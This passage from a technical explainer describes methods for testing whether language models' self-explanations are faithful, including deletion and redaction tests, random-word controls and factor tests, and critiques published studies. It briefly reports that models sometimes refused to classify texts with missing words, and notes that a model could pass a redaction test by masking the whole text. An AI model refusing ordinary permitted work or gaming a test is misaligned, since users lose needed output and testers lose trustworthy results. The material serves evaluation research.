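Before deleting anything, a program has to find the cited words in the input. One of Madsen and colleagues' examples is a review that calls a film about Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". Llama 2 cited "Awful" and "Worst", so a case-sensitive search would have found neither. The same happens if a model cites "cleverness" when the review says "clever". The program then deletes nothing, the answer stays the same, and the explanation appears to fail even though it was never tested. If the matching is too loose, the program deletes text the model didn't cite. For example, a search for the letters "art" would also damage "heart".

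The tester should therefore record how many of the cited words the program found and exclude any reply with no match. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise excludes explanations that break the prompt's format rules. The tester should include such exclusions in the reported count of dropped items.

Repeated words are harder to handle. If a review calls the first half of a film "funny" and the second half "never funny", the model's citation of "funny" could refer to either occurrence. Deleting both is simple and consistent, but it may remove an occurrence that the citation did not refer to.

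Scoring every word avoids this ambiguity only if the model copies the input accurately. One review in Huang and colleagues' study ends "You experience it as you watch", and ChatGPT's list of scores omits the last "you". A program that paired scores with words by position would give that "you" the score for "watch", and "watch" the score for the full stop. Comparing the returned words with the input catches the omission.

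Models also cite text that is not in the input. Elbakian and Carton counted replies that contained no exact quote from the document. For GPT-4 and Gemini, the rate was below 5% on each of the three datasets with shorter documents. On Evidence Inference, it was 40.33% for GPT-4 and 25.0% for Gemini, possibly because the documents are long. Exact matching rejects a genuine quote if one comma is changed, so not all of these quotes were invented. The count also leaves out replies that mix one real quote with several invented ones.

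Fixed factor names solve the spelling problem, but a model can still cite a factor that is absent from the input. In the risk task, for example, it can cite profanity in a prompt that contains none. When Pawar and colleagues compare cited with uncited factors, they give such a citation a score of zero. This seems right, because the model has made a false claim about the input, and discarding the reply would raise the model's average by leaving out one of its clearest mistakes.

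## Deleting the cited words and measuring the change in confidence

After a program finds the cited words in the input, it can delete them and have the model classify the remaining text. Even if the answer stays the same, the model's confidence in it may drop sharply. To detect this, the tester needs to measure f(x), the model's confidence in its original answer given input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester can ask the model to state this number in its reply or use the probability the model assigns to that answer.

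The two measures from the ERASER benchmark are then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited words)

sufficiency drop = f(x) − f(only the cited words)

Suppose a model classifies the review "A wonderful cast, a clever script, and an ending I did not see coming" as "positive" with a confidence of 0.90, and cites "wonderful" and "clever". Without those two words, its confidence falls to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Given only "wonderful clever", its confidence is 0.80, so the sufficiency drop is 0.10. The two words are almost enough to support the answer by themselves, but the rest of the review must support it too, because the model still favors "positive" without them.

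In both formulas, f must be the model's confidence in its original answer. If the model calls the shortened review negative with a confidence of 0.70, then f is 0.30. A program that recorded 0.70 would report a fall of 0.20 instead of 0.60, so a reversed answer would look like a slight loss of confidence.

Published scores also differ in their formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in confidence by the original confidence, which would change the 0.30 above to 0.33. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which tests explanations across languages, scores sufficiency so that higher is better, unlike the sufficiency drop, where lower is better.

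That paper also discusses cited words that are enough by themselves to produce the model's prediction but barely change its confidence when deleted. It treats this pattern as a sign that the explanation is a tidy summary that doesn't reflect the model's actual cues. That may be too harsh, since the model may have used the cited words even if the rest of the text would have been enough without them.

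### Flips and rankings

Huang and colleagues add three measures for explanations that rank the words:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Better score | Result for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flip on removing the top word | Delete the most important word and see whether the label changes | Higher | No flip |
| Fraction of words removed before a flip | Delete words from most to least important until the label changes | Lower | 3/14 = 0.21 |
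| Deletion rank correlation | Delete each word separately and compare the order of the falls with the order of the importance scores | Higher, up to 1 | −0.5 |

The last column continues the invented example. Suppose the model ranks "wonderful" first, "clever" second and "coming" third. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the confidence to 0.80, so the label stays positive. Deleting "clever" as well lowers it to 0.60. Deleting "coming" then leaves "an ending I did not see", which sounds as if the reviewer left early. The confidence drops to 0.45, so deleting three of the 14 words has changed the label.

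For the rank correlation, the program restores the review before each deletion. Suppose the confidence falls by 0.10 without "wonderful", 0.05 without "clever" and 0.12 without "coming". "Coming", which the model ranked third, has the largest effect, and Spearman's rank correlation for the three words is −0.5. Deleting "wonderful" and "clever" separately lowers the confidence by a total of 0.15, but deleting them together lowers it by 0.30, because each word partly compensates for the absence of the other. Measures that delete one word at a time don't capture this combined effect.

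### ChatGPT's explanations compared with occlusion and LIME

Huang and colleagues applied all five measures to ChatGPT's explanations of 100 film-review sentences. They compared these with explanations from occlusion and LIME, the two older deletion-based methods. When ChatGPT answered before explaining, the scores were:

| Measure | Self-explanation | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
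| Sufficiency drop (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Top-word flips (higher is better) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Fraction removed before a flip (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

These explanations scored every word, so the first two rows are based on a sequence of deletions instead of one fixed set of cited words.

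No method is best overall. Occlusion leads on top-word flips, 14 sentences to 7, but it has a built-in advantage because its top word is by definition the one whose deletion moved the confidence most. When ChatGPT explained first, its own explanations had the best comprehensiveness (0.19, against 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for occlusion), while LIME again had the lowest sufficiency drop.

When ChatGPT answered and then listed the top k words, deleting all of them changed the label in 31% of cases. Deleting LIME's top k words changed the label equally often, and LIME's words scored better on comprehensiveness, at 0.18 against 0.11 for ChatGPT's.

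LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence and took about 20 minutes per explanation, so Huang and colleagues suggest self-explanations as a substitute that takes less time and computation. But the tied scores only weakly support this, because the methods mostly ranked different words as important. Perhaps very different lists of words can be equally faithful. Huang and colleagues offer two other possibilities: the measures can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods are mediocre and a much better explanation exists. The tie also may not hold in other settings, since *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites 2024 work in which feature attributions were more faithful than prompted self-explanations.

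The last row of the table is good evidence that the measures were at fault. Occlusion should have a rank correlation of 1, because its importance scores and the test both come from deleting one word at a time. It scored −0.02 here and 0.00 when ChatGPT explained first.

### Why the stated confidence barely moved

ChatGPT's interface did not provide probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence that the model wrote in its reply. Like its importance scores, these numbers were coarse, typically values such as 0.80 or 0.90. Deleting a single word left the stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words when the model explained before answering, and for 54.5% when it answered first.

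Occlusion gives a score of zero to every word whose deletion leaves the model's confidence unchanged, so the program had to put those words in a random order. Huang and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlations to these ties, but the ties are probably only part of the explanation. The words that did change the confidence should still have been ranked apart from the rest, which would normally leave a positive correlation. Variation between calls to the model, or a mistake in the calculation, may have contributed.

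One example shows that confidence can change little even after several deletions. ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." Deleting "ever" made no difference, and deleting "greatest" lowered the confidence to 0.80. It was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies." remained. Deleting "One", which expresses no opinion, then caused the largest drop, to 0.50.

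Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT fills in the missing words or treats the gaps as typing errors, as a person might. "One of the ... movies" sounds like the start of praise. Their prompt may also have contributed, because they instructed the model to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. They added this instruction because models sometimes refused to answer when words were missing. Madsen and colleagues instead let models answer "unknown".

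RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, reacted more than ChatGPT when fine-tuned on the task. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results in which deleting the top word changed about 25% of its labels. They give its rank correlation as about 0.5%, presumably a slip for 0.5, since 0.5% would be as close to zero as ChatGPT's scores. They regard the insensitivity as a limitation of the tests, not of ChatGPT, because a person couldn't put a precise number on one word in a 20-word sentence either. That is a fair point, but the measure still hardly changes when a word is deleted.

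The stated confidence can also be ambiguous. The prompt asked for a label and a confidence in that label, and for one negative review ChatGPT returned "0" for the label and 0.70 for the confidence. The printed formula for top-k flips counts any number above 0.5 as positive, so applied literally it would count this negative answer as positive. Anyone using stated confidence should first convert it to confidence in the original answer.

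### Reading the probability from an open-weight model

If a model's weights are public, the tester can run it and read the probability of each possible next token at the point where it gives its answer. After one deletion from a review, the probability of "positive" might fall from 0.93 to 0.88, even though the model would state its confidence as 0.9 both times. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), an earlier version of the study described above, masked the words that four open-weight models had cited and used such probabilities to measure the effect on the models' predictions.

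Token probabilities don't have the rounding problem, but they can be very close to 0 or 1. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, comprehensiveness is only 0.009, although the odds in favor of the answer have fallen from 999:1 to 99:1. Comparing log odds makes such a change visible. The tester must also decide which tokens count as the answer, since a model may split its probability between "positive" and "Positive".

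### Masking in steps and watching the label

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had access to the models' probabilities but recorded only the labels. They tested Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The models sorted 200 food-recall notices into six types of hazard, such as "biological" or "allergens", and labelled 200 short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The models then listed the phrases that had influenced them most, as many as human annotators had marked in the same text.

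A program masked each text twice, a fifth of its tokens at a time, starting with the cited phrases in the first run and leaving them until last in the second. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first run and late in the second. The first run resembles a comprehensiveness test, and the second a sufficiency test.

Only part of each run tests the explanation, because the program chose at random among tokens of equal importance. Recall notices average 95 characters and have only one or two important words each, so the first step probably masks all the cited words and some others, after which the remaining tokens are masked in random order.

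On the recall notices, masking the cited phrases first changed the label early for all three models, so the phrases mattered. When everything else was masked first, only Llama 3 tended to keep its label, which suggests that the phrases the Gemma models cited were not enough by themselves.

However, the masks may have caused some of those changes. When every token was masked, Gemma 7B answered "foreign bodies" 92% of the time, and Llama 3 responded that the text was missing in 83% of cases. Gemma 2B always answered "biological", which was already its label for about 30% of the notices, so masking the whole text could never change those labels, however good the explanation was. The models also saw different masks, a special "unknown" token for Gemma and "###" for Llama 3, so comparing them measures both the quality of their explanations and their reactions to the masks. Testers could find out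 how many labels can change by classifying a fully masked copy before the experiment.

Randl and colleagues also masked the words that human annotators had marked, to test how well people could guess which words affected the model's answer. On the recall notices, the annotators' choices and the models' own were both among the most faithful explanations. On the film reviews, the annotators' choices were among the best for the two larger models, while the phrases the models cited did no better than methods that estimate each token's importance from the network's gradients. The models' explanations were therefore no more accurate than guesses by people who had only read the text.

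Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are faithful because they mimic human judgement. The film review results support this, since the cited phrases sometimes matched the human choices exactly but were uncorrelated with the gradient-based scores. But a model that relied on the same words as people would also do well in the masking test, so good scores alone can't show that it was mimicking human judgement.

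The models in that study were small, but larger models seem to show the same pattern. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. The phrases the models cited again largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect the models' decisions. The paper describes such an explanation as the model's "guess", based on its training data.

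### Deletion curves for a safety filter

A guardrail is a model that screens prompts before they reach another model. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built one called ARBITER by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts in which the unsafe phrases were already marked. ARBITER labels a prompt safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, quotes the phrases responsible.

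To test the quotes, they deleted the first phrase, the first two, the first three or all of them, and ran ARBITER again each time. They trained three versions of the model on different datasets and tested each version on all three. These are the mean probabilities of "unsafe" for two of the versions, each tested on prompts from the dataset it was trained on:

| Dataset | Intact prompt | First phrase deleted | First two | First three | All |
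|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Comprehensiveness after deleting every quoted phrase was about 0.81 on AEGIS2.0 and 0.44 on WildGuardMix, the highest and lowest of the nine combinations. Islam and colleagues take the results as support for the claim that the quotes are faithful. The quoted phrases clearly mattered a great deal on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, more than half of the original probability remained after they were all deleted, so they can't have been the only thing that made the prompts look unsafe.

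The paper summarises each curve by averaging comprehensiveness over the four deletion settings. It calls this average AOPC, the name Samek and colleagues gave their measure for heat-maps. On AEGIS2.0 the average is 0.69. Samek and colleagues' formula also counts the intact input, where the fall in confidence is always zero, and would give 0.55 for the same four values, so scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

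These probabilities may also be less fine-grained than they look. ARBITER argues for both labels and writes down a winner before it gives the final label, and the winner matched the final label in 99.5% of 200 examples. If the probability comes from the final label, it is probably close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, because the model has already written down its choice. A mean of 0.56 would then reflect little more than the share of shortened prompts, about 56%, that ARBITER still called unsafe. The same could happen with any model that reasons before it answers.

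The test covered only prompts that ARBITER had correctly classified as unsafe, so it provides no evidence about false alarms. A user whose harmless request was blocked would have the most reason to ask which words caused the block.

### Deleting random words for comparison

A fall in confidence doesn't show that the cited words were special, because deleting any words shortens the input and may make it ungrammatical. A random-word control measures how much of the fall would have happened anyway. If the model cited m words, the program deletes m words chosen at random from the same input, records the fall, and repeats this with new random choices. The quantity of interest is

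excess comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness − average fall after deleting m random words

In the film review, deleting "wonderful" and "clever" lowered the model's confidence by 0.30. If deleting random pairs of words lowers it by 0.05 on average, the excess is 0.25, and the cited words mattered much more than most. If random pairs lower it by 0.28, the cited words mattered barely more than words chosen at random.

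The control also penalises explanations that cite too many words. If a model cited all 14 words of the review, its sufficiency drop would be zero and its comprehensiveness would probably be high, because deleting the cited words would leave nothing to classify. But deleting 14 random words removes the same text, so the excess over the control would be zero.

In short inputs, the randomly chosen words often include cited ones. The review has 91 possible pairs of words, and 25 of them contain "wonderful", "clever" or both. This overlap raises the control's average fall in confidence, so the test understates how much more the cited words matter than the others. Drawing only from the uncited words avoids the problem, if there are enough of them.

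Random words are also a weak baseline, because many of them will be words like "a" and "and". A person could do better just by picking the adjectives. Testing whether the model has special insight into its own answer requires a harder comparison, such as the human-marked words that Randl and colleagues used.

Brandl and Eberle ran a control that deleted random words, but they deleted as many words as people had marked. If a model cites more words than people do, its explanation removes more text than the control, which makes the comparison unfair. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a fairer control that matches the number of tokens in the explanation itself. However, its explanations came from separate explainability techniques applied to T5, an older language model, so they were not self-explanations.

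Huang and colleagues, Randl and colleagues (2024), and Islam and colleagues all published results without this random-deletion control. Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with occlusion and LIME, but the published scores don't show whether any of the three methods did better than chance. The ARBITER results don't show how far the probability of "unsafe" would have fallen if the program had deleted the same number of words at random from the same prompts.

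## Redacting words and checking for an "unknown" answer

Comprehensiveness requires a number for the model's confidence. Madsen and colleagues designed a test that needs only the label. If the explanation is good, the model should answer "unknown" when the words it cited are redacted.

The test has two versions. In one, the model lists the words and a program masks them:

1. Classify the review in one session and record the label.
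2. In a second session, ask for the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. Replace every match in the review with [REDACTED].
4. Classify the masked review in a third session, using the same prompt as in step 1.

In the other version, the model masks the words itself. Steps 2 and 3 become a single request to return the review with the important words replaced by [REDACTED]. Madsen and colleagues suggest this may be easier because language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying text.

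Either way, the explanation passes if the model answers "unknown" in step 4. Madsen and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness comes in degrees, but a single label can't express a degree, so they average over many items:

pass rate = (number of masked texts answered "unknown") / (number of masked texts tested)

Suppose the model lists "wonderful" and "clever" for the invented film review, but still answers "positive" after the program masks them. The explanation fails because the surprise ending, which the model did not list, was enough for a positive answer.

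If the model had also listed "ending", "see" and "coming", the third session would receive "A [REDACTED] cast, a [REDACTED] script, and an [REDACTED] I did not [REDACTED] [REDACTED]." The answer would probably be "unknown", so the explanation would pass. The longer list may be more accurate, or it may pass only because it removes five of the 14 words instead of two.

The IMDB prompt also allows the answer "neutral", and a review stripped of its opinions may well read as neutral. A tester should decide beforehand whether "neutral" counts as a pass. A strict test would count it as a failure, because the model could still classify the text.

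### Six published examples

Madsen and colleagues print complete transcripts from Llama 2 70B. These are the outcomes for one item from each of three tasks under the default prompts, with the share of words that the masks covered:

| Task | Who masks | Words masked | Share | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Program | awful, worst | 2/50 = 4% | negative | Fail |
| IMDB | Model | aKelly, America, Irish | 3/50 = 6% | negative | Fail |
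| bAbI-1 | Program | office, back (twice) | 3/13 = 23% | unknown | Pass |
| bAbI-1 | Model | office, bathroom | 2/13 = 15% | office | Fail |
| RTE | Program | Microsoft, Hotmail, storage capacity, 250MB, Google, Yahoo, Lycos | 8/41 = 20% | unknown | Pass |
| RTE | Model | Hotmail, 250MB, Google, Yahoo, Lycos | 5/41 = 12% | unknown | Pass |

In the IMDB item, the complaint about the Ned Kelly film, Llama 2 listed the two words most readers would pick, but the review still sounds negative without them. It calls Kelly's story important, continues with "but this movie is", and then objects to the American setting and the Irish accent. It was correct to fail the list because it was incomplete, although both words on it may have mattered.

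When Llama 2 had to redact the same review itself, it left "awful" and "worst" in place and blanked out a surname, a country and a nationality. It may have taken "redact" in its ordinary sense, since people usually redact documents to hide names and places. That would do less harm on bAbI-1 and RTE, where the answer often depends on a name, a place or a number. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 also did badly on IMDB when it only had to list words. A tester could check whether the word "redact" matters by asking the model to "blank out" words instead.

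In the bAbI-1 item, Mary went back to the office and John to the bathroom, and the question is where Mary is. Llama 2 redacted both places, so a reader could not tell where she was, but it still answered "office". The text in the third session also included a stray comment from the model that it would be difficult to determine where Mary was without the redacted words. The model may have taken "office" from the list of permitted answers, where the word was still visible.

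The model also answered "office" in one of the counterfactual examples, where the edited paragraph put Mary in the hallway. Perhaps it favored that option for this item whatever the paragraph said. If so, failing the redaction check was the correct result, because the word "office" in the paragraph did not decide the answer. But then the pass in the other version is suspect, because it counts in favor of a list that contains the same word. The two versions also differ in whether "back" was masked, which shouldn't affect whether a reader can tell where Mary is.

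In the RTE item, the model must decide whether a news report implies that Microsoft's Hotmail raised its storage capacity to 250MB. Both explanations pass, and both redact Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which the report mentions only as rivals that had made similar moves. Redacting "250MB" alone should have made the answer unknown. A pass therefore shows at most that the redacted words included enough of the important ones.

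### Results for five models

Madsen and colleagues plot their pass rates without printing the numbers. Their text describes these differences:

| Task | Program masks the listed words | Model redacts the text |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Only Mistral 7B does well | Falcon 40B stands out |
| MCTest | Llama 2 70B is not reliable | Falcon 40B stands out, and Llama 2 70B is again not reliable |
| RTE | Llama 2 70B does well, Llama 2 7B very badly | Llama 2 70B does about as well as with listed words |
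| bAbI-1 | Llama 2 70B does well, Llama 2 7B very badly | Llama 2 70B does about as well as with listed words, and Falcon 7B beats Falcon 40B |

The good scores on bAbI-1 make sense to Madsen and colleagues because a human reader would see only two important words in such a paragraph, a person's name and a location. For the same reason, they find it surprising that Falcon 40B did worse there than the smaller Falcon model. A film review can express one opinion in many places, so a complete list of its important words has to be much longer.

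That makes Mistral's lead on IMDB hard to interpret. Mistral may have been better at identifying the words it relied on, or it may have listed more of them, and the pass rate doesn't show which. Falcon 40B's redaction scores have the same problem.

### What similar results in the two versions can show

Madsen and colleagues attribute the similar results in the two versions to the similarity between the two kinds of explanation. The results are also some evidence against one way that masking could distort the test. When a program does the masking, it can miss a word that the model spelled differently, or mask a repeated word in a place the model didn't mean, as it did with John's "back". A model that redacts the text itself avoids both mistakes, so if they had seriously affected the scores, the two versions should have disagreed more.

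However, both versions put the same visible marker into the text and end with the same classification prompt. The marker could prompt the answer "unknown", which would inflate both scores, or the model could fill in the gaps from context, which would lower them. Agreement between the versions is therefore not evidence against either problem.

The two versions can also have similar averages but give different results on individual items. The Ned Kelly review counts as a failure in both versions, although the model chose sensible words in one and irrelevant words in the other. On the bAbI-1 item, one version passed and the other failed. To make the argument convincing, a tester would need to report how often the two versions agree on the same item and compare this with the agreement expected by chance. If each version passes 70% of the time and the results are unrelated, the versions will still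 agree on 58% of items (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Falcon 40B did much better on IMDB and MCTest when it redacted the text itself, while Llama 2 70B's results were similar either way. Falcon's better results may reflect better choices of what to redact, more masks or easier instructions.

Changing the marker to [REMOVED] tests whether the marker's wording matters, but the text still shows where the gaps are. Testing the effect of visible gaps requires a copy without any, such as one that replaces "wonderful" and "clever" with neutral words like "large" and "recent". However, the new words may carry some sentiment too.

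### Answering "unknown" because the masks are visible

The classification prompt warns of redacted words and offers "unknown" as an answer, so the prompt alone may lead a model to answer "unknown" when it sees gaps. Some of Llama 2's replies suggest this. In one variant of the RTE test, its explanation for answering "unknown" was partly that "several blank spaces" might have held important information. In another, its reply cited the paragraph's failure to specify which companies were the rivals, which is irrelevant to Hotmail's storage. These self-explanations are untested, but they justify running a control.

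The random-word control from the previous section works here with labels in place of confidence. For each explanation that masks m words, the program masks m uncited words in a separate copy and records the share of "unknown" answers:

excess pass rate = pass rate − share of "unknown" answers after masking m uncited words

Suppose 60% of explanations pass. If masking uncited words gives "unknown" 10% of the time, the choice of words clearly matters. If it gives "unknown" 50% of the time, most of the passes could have come from gaps anywhere in the text. As before, words such as "the" and "of" make a weak comparison, so the uncited words should be similar in kind to the cited ones where possible.

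### Guessing the missing words

A model can also keep its original answer by working out what the masks hide. In the Ned Kelly review, the hidden word in "the [REDACTED] film I have seen in a long time" must be something like "best" or "worst", and the earlier complaints make clear that it is "worst".

As a check, the tester can open another session, give the model the masked copy and ask it to fill the gaps. If it restores "awful" and "worst", or words with the same meaning, it could infer them from the context. The explanation still fails, because the model was asked for words whose removal would make the sentiment impossible to determine, and it should have listed the revealing context too. But the failure is then no evidence against the words it did list.

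A model can guess from the permitted answers without using the passage, so detecting this requires a different check. The tester masks every word of the passage and asks for a label. The model may still answer "office", just as the Gemma 2B model above answered "biological" for every fully masked recall notice. It will then fail on that item however good its explanation is, so the share of fully masked texts that get the answer "unknown" is a rough ceiling on the pass rate. Rotating the order of the options also helps show whether the model simply prefers option b.

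### Leaving other evidence in the text

Long reviews state the same opinion more than once. If a reviewer calls a film "great" in the opening line and "superb" at the end, a model that lists only "great" fails the check because "superb" is still there after redaction. It gets the same score as a model that lists only the director's name, although its explanation is much better.

Repeating the test shows how incomplete the first list of words was. After a failure, the tester asks the model for the necessary words in the masked copy, masks those too, and has it classify the text again, stopping when the answer is "unknown" or after a fixed number of rounds. An explanation that needs one more round has missed a little of the evidence, while one that needs five has missed most of it. The random control has to mask more words each round to match the total removed.

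A simpler check for sentiment tasks is to have a program search the masked copy for words in a standard list of positive and negative terms. This would have caught "awful" and "worst" in Llama 2's redacted review without another call to the model, but it would have missed the Irish accent.

### Redacting too much

With no limit on the number of masks, a model could pass every item by masking the whole text. Madsen and colleagues would count such an explanation as faithful but of little use to people, and they report that they did not observe it. The six examples above are consistent with this, since Llama 2 masked at most 23% of the words in any of them. But a model can mask too much without masking everything, and the RTE examples include some unnecessary masks.

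The tester should therefore publish the share of words removed beside every pass rate:

masked share = (number of words masked) / (number of words in the original text)

The average alone can mislead because it may not reveal a few fully masked texts among many lightly masked ones. It is better to report separate pass rates for explanations that mask under 10% of the words, 10 to 25%, and more than 25%. Two models are comparable only within the same band. The program should count masked words rather than markers, since a single [REDACTED] replaced both words of "storage capacity".

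After an explanation passes, the tester can restore the masked words one at a time. If the answer stays "unknown" with "Google" restored, masking that word was unnecessary. If restoring any single word leaves the answer unchanged, the list contains words that substitute for one another, and the tester has to try restoring groups. For short lists, this takes only a few extra classifications.

### Allowing only one word

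A stricter way to prevent over-redaction is to fix the number of words in advance. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* required models in its main experiments to name, or blank out, only the single most important word, because a model that lists or redacts many words could pass unfairly. The researchers excluded replies that used a different number of words or broke the format, for instance by altering the rest of the sentence.

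They tested two models based on Llama 2, called Tulu 2, on about 5,000 items from each of three datasets: Sentiment140 (social media posts), SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) and AGNews (the topic of a news headline). These are the scores of the models as released, with the number of usable replies in brackets:

| Model | Dataset | One word listed | One word redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
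| Tulu 2 7B | Sentiment140 | 12.0% (4,600) | 10.2% (886) |
| Tulu 2 7B | SNLI | 19.9% (4,925) | 24.4% (1,330) |
| Tulu 2 7B | AGNews | 24.8% (4,528) | 23.7% (1,743) |
| Tulu 2 13B | Sentiment140 | 14.0% (4,618) | 11.0% (1,291) |
| Tulu 2 13B | SNLI | 17.7% (4,865) | 31.7% (685) |
| Tulu 2 13B | AGNews | 18.5% (4,204) | 14.9% (2,743) |

These percentages come from prompts with no "unknown" option, so they are not comparable with Madsen and colleagues' pass rates. An explanation passes if masking the word changes the label. On Sentiment140, the only labels are "positive" and "negative", so a model that can no longer tell the sentiment has to guess, and it may well guess the original label. The explanation then fails, even though the model was only asked for a word without which the sentiment could not be determined. SNLI allows "maybe", which the model can answer when the evidence is gone.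 That may be one reason why both models scored higher on SNLI.

The scores are low partly because masking a single word usually can't change the label. To find the best word to mask, the researchers masked each word of a post in turn and kept the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. On 1,000 Sentiment140 posts, masking this word changed the label only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. With two labels, almost no other choice of one word could do better. On the same posts, masking the words the models listed changed the label 12.4% and 13.4% of the time. So the smaller model achieved about 36% of what was possible and the larger about 44%, which is still poor but much better than the raw scores.

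The shares of usable replies cast doubt on the idea that copying makes redaction easy. Between 84% and 99% of replies were usable when the models listed a word, but only 14% to 55% were when they had to return the text with one word blanked out. The researchers treat the excluded replies as failures to follow instructions, not as evidence of unfaithfulness. That is reasonable, but it means the listing and redacting scores cover very different sets of items. On SNLI, the larger model scores 31.7% for redacting and 17.7% for listing among usable replies, but about 4% and 17% as a share of all items.

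The researchers also lifted the word limit on Sentiment140. Removing the listed words then changed the label in 21.6% of cases for the smaller model and 23.4% for the larger, compared with 12.0% and 14.0% under the limit. The longer lists removed more text, which alone made some increase likely. Redaction showed almost no benefit, with the smaller model's score falling from 10.2% to 7.4% and the larger model's rising from 11.0% to 12.5%.

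## Testing named factors one at a time in structured inputs

Many of the problems with redacting a film review arise because the review is free text. The model may misspell a word it cites, the reviewer may repeat the same opinion elsewhere, and the masks leave visible gaps. A record with named fields, such as a client profile, avoids most of these problems. If the model cites "age", a program can find that field and change its value from 64 to 30 instead of leaving a gap.

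Tables also let a tester look for general patterns in what a model relies on. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, point out that every row has the same named columns, so a tester can remove one column from all the rows and measure how much the model relied on it. A word like "clever" may appear in only one review, so removing it may show only how the model handled that review.

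Fields aren't fully independent, though. If a program moves a client's net worth to the lowest band and leaves their investible assets in the highest, the record describes someone who can invest more than they own. The model's output may then change because of the contradiction rather than the lower net worth.

### The necessity score and the sufficiency score

Pawar and colleagues test each factor in two ways. They change that factor alone, and they keep that factor while removing the others:

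necessity score = (trials in which changing the factor changes the answer) / (valid trials)

sufficiency score = (trials in which keeping only that factor preserves the answer) / (valid trials)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A higher score means more influence, unlike the sufficiency drop, where lower is better.

The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" come from the study of causation. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definitions of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A cause is necessary to the extent that, where both it and the effect occurred, the effect would not have occurred without it. It is sufficient to the extent that, where neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the effect. The necessity score follows the first definition closely, but the sufficiency score departs from the second because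 it starts from a record that already received the answer and removes information from it. A test closer to Pearl's definition would put the age 64 into the records of younger clients who had received a different recommendation.

### When either of two factors is enough

Suppose a model recommends a retirement specialist to any client who is over 60 or whose main goal is retirement, and a general advisor to everyone else. A 64-year-old client wants to plan for retirement, and the model cites both age and goal. These are the tests:

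| Version of the record | Age | Goal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | retirement | specialist |
| Age changed | 30 | retirement | specialist |
| Goal changed | 64 | buying a home | specialist |
| Only age kept | 64 | [UNKNOWN] | specialist |
| Only goal kept | [UNKNOWN] | retirement | specialist |
| Both changed | 30 | buying a home | general advisor |

Each factor scores zero on necessity and one on sufficiency. The model was right to cite the age, but a tester who changed only the age would conclude that it was irrelevant and the citation was wrong. Only the last row shows that the two factors together decided the answer. If the model had required both conditions, each factor would score one on necessity and zero on sufficiency.

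Watson and colleagues recommend testing sets of factors for this reason. They define a set's necessity as the share of cases with a given answer that contain at least one of the set's factors. In this example, age (old or young) and goal (retirement or home) form four combinations, three of which lead to the specialist. Age covers two of those three, so it scores 2/3, while age and goal together cover all three and score 1.

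Another way to credit redundant factors is SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory. It averages the effect of adding a factor over every possible order of adding the factors. Here age gets full credit when it comes first and none when it comes after the goal, so each factor gets half the credit.

Both approaches take many more calls to the model. A profile with 18 fields has 153 pairs, so testing each pair three times would take 459 calls, compared with 54 for testing each field alone. A tester can start with pairs of cited factors, since three factors make only three pairs, but this can miss redundancy between a cited factor and one the model left out.

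Sufficiency scores can also give false positives. If the model recommends the retirement specialist even when every field is [UNKNOWN], every field gets a sufficiency score of 1, including the client's preferred way of communicating. Testing a fully masked copy, as in the redaction tests, would reveal this, but Pawar and colleagues report no such control.

### Advisors for clients and risk scores for prompts

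Pawar and colleagues all work at the bank BNY, and their two tasks resemble jobs a bank might give a model. In the first, the model reads one of 100 client profiles, each with 18 fields, and picks the best match from a fixed pool of 13 advisors. In the second, it reads one of 100 prompts and scores the risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. With each answer, the model lists the three factors it cites as most influential, in order, using the fixed names described earlier.

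To measure necessity, the researchers replaced a client field's value with a very different valid one, or deleted a risk segment. To measure sufficiency, they set the other 17 client fields to [UNKNOWN], or deleted the other risk segments and kept the ordinary request. They ran every intervention three times.

They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The paper counts these as eight models and averages over them:

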